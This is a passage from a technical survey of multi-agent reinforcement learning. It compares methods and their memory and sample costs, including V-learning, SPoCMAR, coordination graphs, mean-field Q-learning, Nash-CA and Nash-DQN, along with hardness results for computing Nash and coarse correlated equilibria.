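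As with optimistic Nash Q-learning, a log of the changes would be smaller. It takes $n|A|T$ numbers, which for a million episodes is 800 MB with two agents and 4 GB with ten. For the 500 million episodes in the bound, the log for ten agents reaches 2 TB.

Jin and colleagues point out that writing down a correlated policy directly takes $H|S||A|^n$ numbers, while V-learning's record grows only linearly with the number of agents. In the running example with ten agents, the record is still larger than the direct form, which would take 781 GB. With eleven agents, the record takes 2.2 TB and the direct form 3.9 TB. Avoiding the joint-action table therefore saves a lot of memory during learning, but it makes the output smaller only when there are many agents.

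In two-player zero-sum games, a variant called monotonic V-learning doesn't need the record. Its value estimates can only decrease, and its output policy at each state and step is a weighted average of the agent's past action probabilities there. This is a Markov policy with $H|S||A|$ numbers per player, or 400 KB. The variant relies on all equilibria of a zero-sum game having the same value, which the estimates approach from above. Jin and colleagues don't extend it to general-sum games.

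### Why this doesn't work for Nash equilibria

Outside special classes such as two-player zero-sum games, V-learning's output may no longer be an equilibrium once the correlation is removed, as in the earlier example of Chicken. No other method can efficiently find an equilibrium without correlation in every game with many agents.

The proof concerns one-shot games in which each of $n$ agents has two actions. An algorithm may name any joint action and learn every agent's exact payoff, which counts as one query. Reading the whole game takes $2^n$ queries. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) proved that even a randomised algorithm needs $2^{\Omega(n)}$ queries to find a well-supported approximate equilibrium, in which every action an agent sometimes plays must be nearly optimal. ($\Omega(n)$ means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to $n$.)

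The usual approximate equilibrium is less strict, because an agent may sometimes play a bad action if its average loss is small. *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Cheng and Tang, 2015) proved a bound of $2^{\Omega(n/\log n)}$ for this version, and *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) raised it to $2^{\Omega(n)}$.

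The idea resembles the End of the Line problem. A long hidden path runs along the edges of an $m$-dimensional cube, which has $2^m$ corners. A function moves the points of the cube along the path, and only points near the path's far end stay where they are. In the game built from this function, one group of agents encodes a point of the cube in its strategies. A second group earns rewards for playing the point to which the function moves the first group's point, and the first group earns rewards for copying the second. In equilibrium, both groups must play nearly the same point, so the function barely moves it, and finding an equilibrium therefore locates the end of the path. A payoff query reveals the function only around one place in the cube, so an algorithm can do little better than follow the path, which may be exponentially long. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate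 Nash Equilibria* (2018) traces part of this approach to an earlier query bound for approximate fixed points by Hirsch and colleagues.

Song and colleagues extend the bound to stochastic games, since a one-shot game is a stochastic game with one step, and playing it once gives the learner no more information than a query. Noisy rewards or additional states can only make the task harder. The bound holds for a small constant error and does not specify the constant in the exponent, so it gives no figure for ten agents. It is also uninformative for two agents, where the obstacle is computing an equilibrium rather than collecting data.

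Letting the agents communicate doesn't help either. In *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, Babichenko (2016) considers agents that know their own payoffs completely and exchange messages. In the worst case, they must still exchange exponentially many bits in total, even if a small fraction of them is allowed to play badly.

These are worst-case results, so they don't contradict the guarantees for weakly acyclic and zero-sum games. They mean that no improvement to V-learning or independent Q-learning will find Nash equilibria quickly in all games with many agents. The 2013 article reaches the same conclusion about adaptive dynamics, in which agents adjust their strategies as they play. In some games, these dynamics need time exponential in the number of agents to reach an approximate equilibrium.

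### Policies without a history

A policy that depends only on the current state and step is easier to use than one rebuilt from a training record. When the game is known, solving the stage games backwards from the last step gives a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of this kind, as Golowich describes. If each stage game's solution is within $\varepsilon$ of a CCE, the errors over $H$ steps add up to at most $H\varepsilon$.

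Learning such a policy is harder, because the agents must reach a state before they can learn how to act in it. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang solve this in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) with an algorithm called SPoCMAR, which keeps a collection of policies known to reach particular states. Working backwards from the last step, it uses these policies to reach each step $h$, where each agent runs a bandit algorithm with the values of later steps held fixed. The algorithm assigns the highest possible value to states the agents can't yet reach reliably, which draws the agents towards them. After each backward pass, it plays the new policy to see which states it reaches. If the policy reaches new states often enough, the algorithm adds it to the collection and makes another pass. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the policy. Each additional pass requires at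 least one new combination of state and step, so there are at most $H|S|+1$ passes.

The bound is about $H^{10}|S|^3|A|/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, which is polynomial and doesn't contain $|A|^n$. In the running example at $\varepsilon = 1$, it comes to $5 \times 10^{19}$ episodes, 100 billion times V-learning's bound. Liu and colleagues' joint-action bound is lower for up to 13 agents. The output is Markov but not necessarily small, because at each state and step the policy draws at random from the list of joint actions that the agents played there in the last pass.

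#### Stationary policies

In a discounted game that never ends, one might prefer a policy that ignores the time step as well. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard, even with two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed error. (For a fixed error, the proof requires the equilibrium condition to hold from every state. If it has to hold only from the initial states, the fixed-error result depends on an unproved conjecture.)

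This is surprising because a CCE of a one-shot game is easy to compute. But with a stationary policy, there is no last step from which to work backward. If play can return to a state, the policy there affects that state's own future value, so the agents need a policy and values that are consistent with each other in every state at once.

Daskalakis and colleagues' proof, like Hansen and Nie's, uses games in which only one agent has a choice in each state. The agents' choices within a state therefore can't be correlated, so every CCE amounts to a Nash equilibrium. This left open the possibility that a stationary CCE is easy to find in games where correlation makes a difference.

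*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) ruled this out for an important class of games, in which both players affect the rewards but only one, the controller, affects the next state. The other player earns a reward for matching the controller's action. The controller's immediate reward depends mainly on the other player, so it chooses its action mainly for the effect on the next state. The proof links states so that the players' strategies carry out the steps of a logical circuit. Any stationary CCE then gives a solution to the circuit, even if the players' actions are correlated. Computing a stationary CCE in these games is PPAD-complete with two actions per player.

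These single-controller games avoid the difficulty if a shared seed, drawn once at the start, selects a complete stationary policy for each player. Each player can efficiently achieve low regret over whole policies, and the mixture of the policies they used is a CCE. This mixture isn't Markov, because the seed links the players' actions in different states.

Letting the policy depend on time is a more general solution, and often a practical one. Daskalakis and colleagues cut off a discounted game after $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 1% of the largest possible value, that is 46 steps, so the policy needs 46 sets of probabilities per state instead of one.

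### With a simulator

SPoCMAR uses many of its samples to reach each state, which is unnecessary with a simulator that can start in any state. Q-FTRL, an algorithm for this setting, works backwards through the steps. At each state, it tries every action of every agent while the other agents draw theirs from their current strategies. One such round takes $n|A|$ simulated plays, instead of the $|A|^n$ needed to try every joint action. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives Q-FTRL's total for a CCE as about $H^4|S|\,n|A|/\varepsilon^2$ samples. If agents have different numbers of actions, the sum of those numbers replaces $n|A|$. For ten agents in the running example, the total is 500 million at $\varepsilon = 1$, while sampling every joint action equally often takes 98 trillion.

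A simulator may be inaccurate, though, so an equilibrium of the simulated game may not be an equilibrium of the real one. In November 2026 Wang extended this kind of result to robust games, in which each agent judges a policy by its worst case. To create the worst case, an imagined adversary can move up to a share $\rho$ of the probability from the simulated next states to other states, for every state, joint action and step.

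A single observed next state can't give an unbiased estimate of the worst case for every joint action, a difficulty that ordinary games don't have. To see why, suppose $\rho = 1/2$ and two equally likely joint actions lead to states worth 0 and 1. The adversary can't lower the first value but can cut the second to 1/2, so the average is 1/4. If the learner first mixed the two outcomes, it would see a coin toss between 0 and 1, which the adversary could turn into a certain 0.

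Wang's algorithm draws a joint action from the agents' current strategies and simulates a batch of next states for it. Every agent computes its own worst case from the same batch and passes the result to its bandit. The bound is about $H^5D^4|S||A|/\varepsilon^4$ samples, where $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$. The previous bound for this model, by Shi and colleagues, is about $H^3D|S||A|^n/\varepsilon^2$. The power of $\varepsilon$ doubles because a smaller error requires larger batches as well as more rounds.

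In the running example with $\rho = 1/2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, Wang's formula gives the lower sample count for six or more agents. For ten agents, it gives 8 billion samples, compared with 20 trillion from the other formula. But the 8 billion figure leaves out the constants Wang states, and with them the algorithm would draw about 400 trillion samples at 95% confidence.

The output is a Markov policy. Wang stores it as a list of every strategy the agents used at each state and step, which avoids building a joint-action table. For ten agents with these settings, however, the list for one state at the first step has about 1.8 billion numbers, compared with 9.8 million in the joint distribution it replaces.

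## Shrinking the table with structure or approximation

V-learning avoids the joint-action table, but in most general-sum games it doesn't find a Nash equilibrium. Some games have a structure that makes a much smaller table sufficient, and a few of these structures also make Nash equilibria easier to find. In the running example, ten agents' joint-action tables hold 98 billion entries. If one of the following assumptions holds, a few million numbers are enough:

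| Assumption about the game | Method | Numbers stored while learning | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's value is a sum over neighbouring pairs on a ring | Coordination graph | 250,000 | Best joint action for the team |
| Each agent's value depends on itself and two neighbours | Graphical game | 1.25 million | Approximate Nash equilibrium |
| Only the number of agents taking each action matters | Mean-field Q-learning | 3.6 million per learner | Mean-field equilibrium |
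| One function tracks every agent's gains | Nash-CA (10 steps) | 500,000 | Approximate Nash equilibrium |
| 50 features of an agent's own action predict its values | Per-agent linear learning (10 steps) | 250,000 | Approximate CCE |

These methods still return an answer when their assumption is false, so the user has to test it separately.

### Agents that affect only their neighbours

*Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) introduced graphical games, which are one-shot, general-sum games in which an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours in a graph. If a neighbourhood has $k$ members, including the agent itself, the agent's payoff table has $|A|^k$ entries instead of $|A|^n$. Q-values with the same property would take $n|S||A|^k$ entries. On a ring $k$ is 3, so ten agents in the running example would need 1.25 million entries,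 or 10 MB.

But local rewards don't guarantee local Q-values. If all ten agents influence the next state, each Q-value depends on all ten actions. Even when agents influence only their neighbours' positions, the effects spread by one neighbour per step and can reach everyone on a ring of ten within five steps. Small tables are therefore usually an approximation in a stochastic game, and Kearns and colleagues' guarantees cover only the one-shot game.

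Their algorithm finds equilibria when the graph is a tree:

1. Pick one agent as the root and start from the agents furthest from it.
2. For each agent and its neighbour on the root's side, record which pairs of strategies are compatible. A pair is compatible if the agents further out have strategies that, together with this pair, leave nobody on that branch with a reason to deviate.
3. At the root, pick a strategy that is compatible with every branch.
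4. Work back outwards, giving each agent a strategy that matches the choices already made.

To keep the records finite, the program rounds probabilities to a grid. This takes less computation than searching over all joint strategies, but still too much to repeat after every play. For a chain of agents with two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, the proof requires a grid of about 1,500 steps to keep the error to 0.1, so the program checks about 3.5 billion combinations per agent. A coarser grid may work in practice. In an eight-agent example, Kearns and colleagues use steps of 0.01, which would mean about a million combinations per agent on a chain.

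The cost also grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (2016) removes this dependence for trees. For other graphs, the program can merge agents until a tree remains. For example, a ring of ten agents folds into a chain of five pairs, each acting as one agent with 25 actions. The tree algorithm can also select an equilibrium by looking for the one with the highest total payoff or the highest minimum payoff.

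#### Coordination graphs, for shared rewards only

If all agents receive the same reward, they need the best joint action rather than an equilibrium computation. Guestrin, Koller and Parr showed in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* how to find it when the team's value is a sum of small terms. Their four-agent example is

$$Q = Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + Q_4(a_3,a_4)$$

A coordination graph has an edge between any two agents that share a term. A ring of ten agents has ten edges, each with 25 entries per state, so 1,000 states require 250,000 entries, or 2 MB.

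Variable elimination finds the best joint action exactly by removing one agent at a time. In the example, agent 4 shares terms only with agents 2 and 3. For each of their 25 pairs of actions, the program finds agent 4's best reply and stores the resulting value in a new term, $e(a_2,a_3)$, which replaces agent 4's terms. On the ring of ten, eight such steps take 125 sums each and leave two agents with 25 combinations, so the search evaluates 1,025 sums instead of 9.8 million.

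The saving depends on the graph. *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) notes that computation grows exponentially with the induced width, which is the largest number of neighbours any agent has when the program removes it. If every pair of agents shares a term, removing the first agent already takes $|A|^n$ sums, although the terms need only 45 × 25 × 1,000 = 1.1 million entries for ten agents.

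For such graphs, *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation* (Kok and Vlassis, 2006) finds an approximately best joint action by passing messages along the edges. Each message lists, for each action of the receiving agent, the best payoff available from that edge, taking into account what the sending agent could earn elsewhere. The method is exact on trees but not always on graphs with loops.

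A more basic error can arise when each pair's backup takes its own maximum, because two pairs may assume different actions for an agent they share. Suppose agent 2 belongs to two pairs. Its pair with agent 1 earns 10 if agent 2 goes left, and its pair with agent 3 earns 10 if agent 2 goes right. The two maximums add up to 20, but agent 2 can't go both ways, so the team can earn only 10. More data doesn't correct this error. A program can reduce it by first choosing one joint action for the whole team at the next state and then using each pair's value for that action.

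*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) lets each pair of agents take its own maximum and includes the resulting error in its bound. The bound also includes errors from imperfect message passing, limited data and the neural network. Errors from the backup and the message passing are multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The analysis assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action.

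Their method connects every pair of agents and uses one network for all pairs, so the number of weights doesn't grow with team size. Each message has $|A|$ entries, and each entry is a maximum over $|A|$ options, so the computation per message is proportional to $|A|^2$, not $|A|$ as they state. For ten agents with five actions each, one round of messages takes about 2,250 sums.

The experiments used teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents that had to cover the same number of landmarks without colliding. The five baselines included independent Q-learning and MAPPO, which trains policies directly on a shared reward. With three agents, the new method covered 70% to 82% of the landmarks at 93% to 99% safety. No baseline reached that range. With ten agents, MAPPO sometimes matched the new method's coverage, but less consistently. Teams of more than four used smaller agents, which makes collisions easier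 to avoid, so the ten-agent result is weaker evidence that the method scales.

In *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr guarantee a jointly optimal action only within the limits of the chosen representation. One can test those limits by changing the action of an agent outside a group while holding the state and the group's actions fixed. If the group's average target changes by more than noise would explain, the graph is missing a connection.

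### Replacing the other agents by their average

Mean-field Q-learning drops the other agents' identities. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start by assuming that an agent's value is an average over its $N_i$ neighbours:

$$Q_i(s,\vec a) = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k} Q_i(s,a_i,a_k) \approx Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the mean action, the share of neighbours that take each action. If three of nine neighbours go left and six go right, the mean action is one third left and two thirds right.

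To justify the approximation, Yang and colleagues expand $Q_i$ around the mean action. The first-order terms cancel because the neighbours' deviations from their mean add to zero. The second-order remainder for each neighbour lies between $-2M$ and $2M$, where $M$ measures how sharply the function can curve.

This bound covers only the approximation step. With a finite set of actions, one can define the value at a mean action as the weighted average of the values at the individual actions, which removes the error from this step. The equation before it poses a more serious risk because it treats all neighbours alike. Suppose agent 1 has nine neighbours, including agent 2, and earns 9 if agent 2 goes left and 0 otherwise. If one neighbour goes left, agent 1 can't tell from the mean action whether it was agent 2. The true value is 9 or 0, but the learned value is 1 if each neighbour is equally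 likely to have gone left.

#### Storage and updates

If only the number of agents taking each action matters, a table indexed by those counts is exact. Nine other agents can split among five actions in 715 ways, so one learner needs 1,000 × 5 × 715 = 3.6 million entries, or 29 MB. For a fixed number of actions, the number of splits is polynomial in $n$, but with 1,000 agents it reaches 42 billion. Yang and colleagues therefore use a neural network that takes the mean action as an input.

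The backup has the usual form. To compute $V_i(s')$, the program draws the neighbours' actions from their current policies, forms the mean action and averages the agent's own $|A|$ values. With ten agents, this takes a few dozen operations per learner. Each agent chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_i(s,a,\bar a_i))$, so a larger $\beta$ favours the best action more strongly. Yang and colleagues print the exponent with a minus sign, which would favour the worst action, but *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula with a plus sign.

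Agents don't know the current mean action when they choose, so they use the previous one. *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) warns that this can delay their responses to each other. For example, if all drivers see that the main road was full, they may all take the side road, find it full, and switch back.

#### What the agents reach

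The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the method as Nash Q-learning with a different goal, a mean-field Nash equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to average behaviour. Yang and colleagues state that the values converge to those of an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Their theorem has the same narrow scope as Hu and Wellman's and allows the alternation between global optima and saddle points that Bowling objected to.

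Two further requirements are in tension. For the iteration to settle, agents must respond only weakly to changes in the mean action, so $\beta$ must be small and play nearly random. But the theorem also requires the agents to become greedy, which calls for a large $\beta$.

The experiments used far more agents than a joint-action table could handle. In one, each agent picked a whole number from 0 to 9, and the team's reward was highest when the total was about 445. With 100 agents, every method did well, but this is weak evidence of learning because random choices already give an average total of 450. With 500 and 1,000 agents, random play earns almost nothing. The two mean-field methods still learned to coordinate, while all four baselines, including independent Q-learning, failed.

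In simulated battles between armies of 64, mean-field Q-learning beat independent Q-learning. But independent Q-learning did far better than the mean-field version of actor-critic, a method that trains a separate policy. Observing the mean action therefore wasn't enough to make an algorithm competitive.

#### Results from 2026

*An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) analyses Q-learners on a network and explicitly assumes that neighbours choose independently once the population's average strategy is given. This assumption fails when agents have learned to coordinate. Suppose nine neighbours all go left half the time and all go right the other half. Their average strategy is an even split, but nine agents choosing independently with those odds would all agree only 0.4% of the time.

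*MEMOA* (Yang, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound for a narrower class of games, in which agents predict a common target, their predictions evolve linearly and their costs are quadratic. Each agent follows a formula that uses only its own state and the population average. With $n$ agents, the bound on the gap between this formula and the exact Nash policy shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The total computation is linear in $n$, while solving for the exact equilibrium takes time proportional to at least $n^{2.37}$.

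The agents in *MEMOA* don't have to be identical, but their inputs must have the same means and second moments, and different agents' inputs must be uncorrelated. The method computes its policy from a known model instead of learning Q-values, so the $1/n$ bound doesn't carry over to mean-field Q-learning in general stochastic games.

The assumption is easy to test in a simulator by swapping the actions of two neighbours, which leaves the mean action unchanged, and comparing the average targets before and after. If the averages differ, it matters which neighbour takes which action. Sorting agents into a few types, with a separate mean action for each, may then help, but it makes the table larger.

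### Markov potential games

In a Markov potential game, a single function $\Phi$ of all the agents' policies tracks every agent's incentives. If agent $i$ changes its policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ and the others keep theirs, then

$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

Games with a common reward qualify, with the shared value as $\Phi$. So do some games in which the agents' interests conflict. Chicken is a one-state example, with $\Phi = 1$ when exactly one agent dares and 0 otherwise. If both agents yield and one switches to daring, its payoff rises from 4 to 5 and $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 1. If the other then dares too, its payoff and $\Phi$ both fall from 1 to 0.

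An agent that improves its own value also raises $\Phi$, so improvements can't go round in a circle. Song and colleagues use this in Nash-CA, which reduces the game to a series of single-agent problems:

1. Fix all the agents' policies.
2. For each agent in turn, use single-agent reinforcement learning to find a near-best response to the others.
3. Estimate how much each agent would gain by switching.
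4. If no gain exceeds the tolerance, stop. Otherwise, let the agent with the largest gain switch, and repeat.

Each switch raises $\Phi$ by roughly $\varepsilon$ or more, so there can be only about $\Phi_{\max}/\varepsilon$ switches, where $\Phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential. Learning a near-best response takes about $H^3|S||A|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes per agent. The total is therefore about

$$\frac{\Phi_{\max}\,H^3|S|\,n|A|}{\varepsilon^3}$$

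episodes. If agents have different numbers of actions, their sum replaces $n|A|$. In the running example with $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, a round takes 50 million episodes. Song and colleagues bound $\Phi_{\max}$ by $Hn$, here 100, which gives 5 billion episodes in total. The sample count grows with the sum of the action counts, but with this bound on $\Phi_{\max}$ it is quadratic in $n$. With a common reward, $\Phi_{\max}$ is at most $H$, and the total falls to 500 million.

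If each single-agent learner uses Q-learning, it stores $H|S||A|$ entries, so ten agents together store 500,000 entries (4 MB). Each backup compares five numbers. A model-based learner would also need a transition model. The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium with independent strategies. The exponential query bound doesn't apply because the hard games used to prove it have no potential function.

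If a one-shot game has a potential, then whenever two agents switch actions in turn until they are back where they started, the gains of whoever moves must sum to zero. In Chicken, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. In the stage game solved by hand earlier, which has no pure equilibrium, it is 2 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 8, so that game has no potential.

In a stochastic game, the same test has to use whole policies and their long-run values, because testing each state separately isn't enough. In the turn-taking games of Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, only one agent acts in each state, so every state passes trivially. But a Markov potential game always has an equilibrium in pure policies, and the turn-taking game described earlier has only a mixed stationary equilibrium, so it isn't a Markov potential game. If Nash-CA returns to an earlier set of policies after several clear improvements, that is a sign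 that no potential exists.

### Neural networks in place of tables

A neural network can estimate Q-values for states it has never visited, so its size doesn't have to grow with $|S|$. The number of joint actions is harder to avoid. With ten agents, each agent's network needs 9.8 million outputs if it has one per joint action. If the layer before the outputs has 128 units, the final layer alone has 1.25 billion weights per agent.

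If the joint action is an input instead, the network can be small and use less memory than a table. But a general-purpose equilibrium solver still needs all $n|A|^n$ payoffs of the stage game, so the program must evaluate the network 98 million times per update. At 20,000 multiplications per evaluation, that is about 2 trillion multiplications before the solver starts, which takes longer than reading the payoffs from a table.

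#### Nash-DQN with two agents

Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, avoid this problem by considering only two-player zero-sum games. Their Nash-DQN stores past plays and trains the network on random batches of them. For each play in a batch, it solves the stage game at the next state using a delayed copy of the network, and uses the result as the target. A batch of 100 plays therefore requires 100 solves, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation.

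They compared Nash-DQN with four methods that repeatedly train best responses to past or current opponents. To measure how exploitable a policy was, they froze it and trained a new opponent against it. The table gives the best model's score for each method, and lower is better:

| Game | Best of the four baselines | Nash-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| SlimeVolley | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| Boxing | 27.63 | −74.57 |
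| Double Dunk | 2.61 | −0.25 |
| Pong | 3.59 | −1.72 |
| Tennis | 2.87 | −0.35 |
| Surround | 1.32 | 1.03 |

Nash-DQN did better in five of the six games, although the text claims an advantage in all six. The games are symmetric, so a true best response would earn at least 0 against any policy. A negative score, such as −74.57, means that the new opponent failed to find even a break-even strategy, so it doesn't show how exploitable the policy is. With five times as much training, opponents did exploit the Double Dunk policy.

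Smaller tests on randomly generated games are easier to interpret because the results could be compared with exact equilibrium strategies. With six states and six actions per player, trained opponents earned 0.14 against Nash-DQN, 0.51 against the best baseline and 0.04 against the exact equilibrium.

#### Learning state values

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) adapts Nash Q-learning to a seven-player board game by learning state values instead of joint-action values, so the network needs only one output per player. To get the stage-game payoff for a joint action, the program computes the next state and looks up its value. Ding and colleagues point out that this requires transitions to be known and deterministic, and rewards to depend only on the next state. The method also removes only the need to store joint-action values, since a solver that considers every joint action still has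 to evaluate all of them.

#### Networks that restrict the game

Limiting the games that the network can represent does remove the exponential growth with the number of agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets* (2025) uses a method by Casgrain and colleagues, also called Nash-DQN, for agents whose actions are numbers, such as quantities to trade. The method splits each Q-value into a state value and an advantage that is quadratic in all the agents' actions. The network outputs the coefficients of that quadratic for each state.

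Suppose agent 1's advantage is $-(a_1 - 0.5a_2 - 1)^2$ and agent 2's is $-(a_2 - 0.5a_1)^2$. Their best responses are $a_1 = 1 + 0.5a_2$ and $a_2 = 0.5a_1$, so the equilibrium is $a_1 = 4/3$ and $a_2 = 2/3$. With ten agents, the program solves ten linear equations, which takes several hundred multiplications. Together, the quadratic functions have fewer than 700 coefficients per state.

The equations have a single solution unless they are degenerate, so the method can't represent a stage game with several separate equilibria, such as Chicken. It also fits sudden jumps badly, as in an auction where a slightly higher bid wins everything. If prediction errors near these jumps stay large even with a bigger network, the quadratic form is probably the cause.

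### Features of the joint action and features per agent

Linear approximation shows most clearly where the exponential growth comes from. The learner describes each situation by $d$ numbers, called features, and predicts values as their weighted sum. The features can describe the whole joint action or only the agent's own action. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) compares the two choices in robust games, where each agent plans for its worst case.

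A table is the special case with one feature per entry. Features of the joint action then give $d = |S||A|^n$, or 9.8 billion for ten agents in the running example, while features of each agent's own action give $d = |S||A| = 5{,}000$. Gai and Shi use per-agent features $\phi_i$ and assume that, for all policies $\pi_{-i}$ of the other agents,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\bigl[R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\bigr] = \phi_i(s,a_i)^\top\theta_i(\pi_{-i})$$

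The next-state probabilities must satisfy a similar equation. The features stay fixed, but the weights $\theta_i$ may change whenever the other agents change their policies. Estimates made against old policies can therefore become outdated, as in independent Q-learning.

With a simulator, Gai and Shi's algorithm finds an approximate robust CCE from about $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples. This bound does not include the number of states or joint actions. With 50 features, $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, it is 125 trillion samples. With all 5,000 features of the tabular case, it is $1.25 \times 10^{20}$, which is below the joint-action bound for robust games only with 20 or more agents (with $\rho = 1/2$, as before). The result is therefore most useful when a few features describe a very large state space.

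A standard regression on $d$ features stores a $d \times d$ matrix and takes about $d^2$ operations per update. With 50 features, each agent stores 2,500 numbers per step, so ten agents store 250,000 over ten steps. As with V-learning, playing the equilibrium may require storing further records.

The assumption has to hold for every policy the other agents might use, so a good fit against one set of opponents isn't enough. A user can fit the weights while the others play at random, then fit them again after the others have trained. If the errors are much larger the second time, the features leave out something that matters under the new policies.
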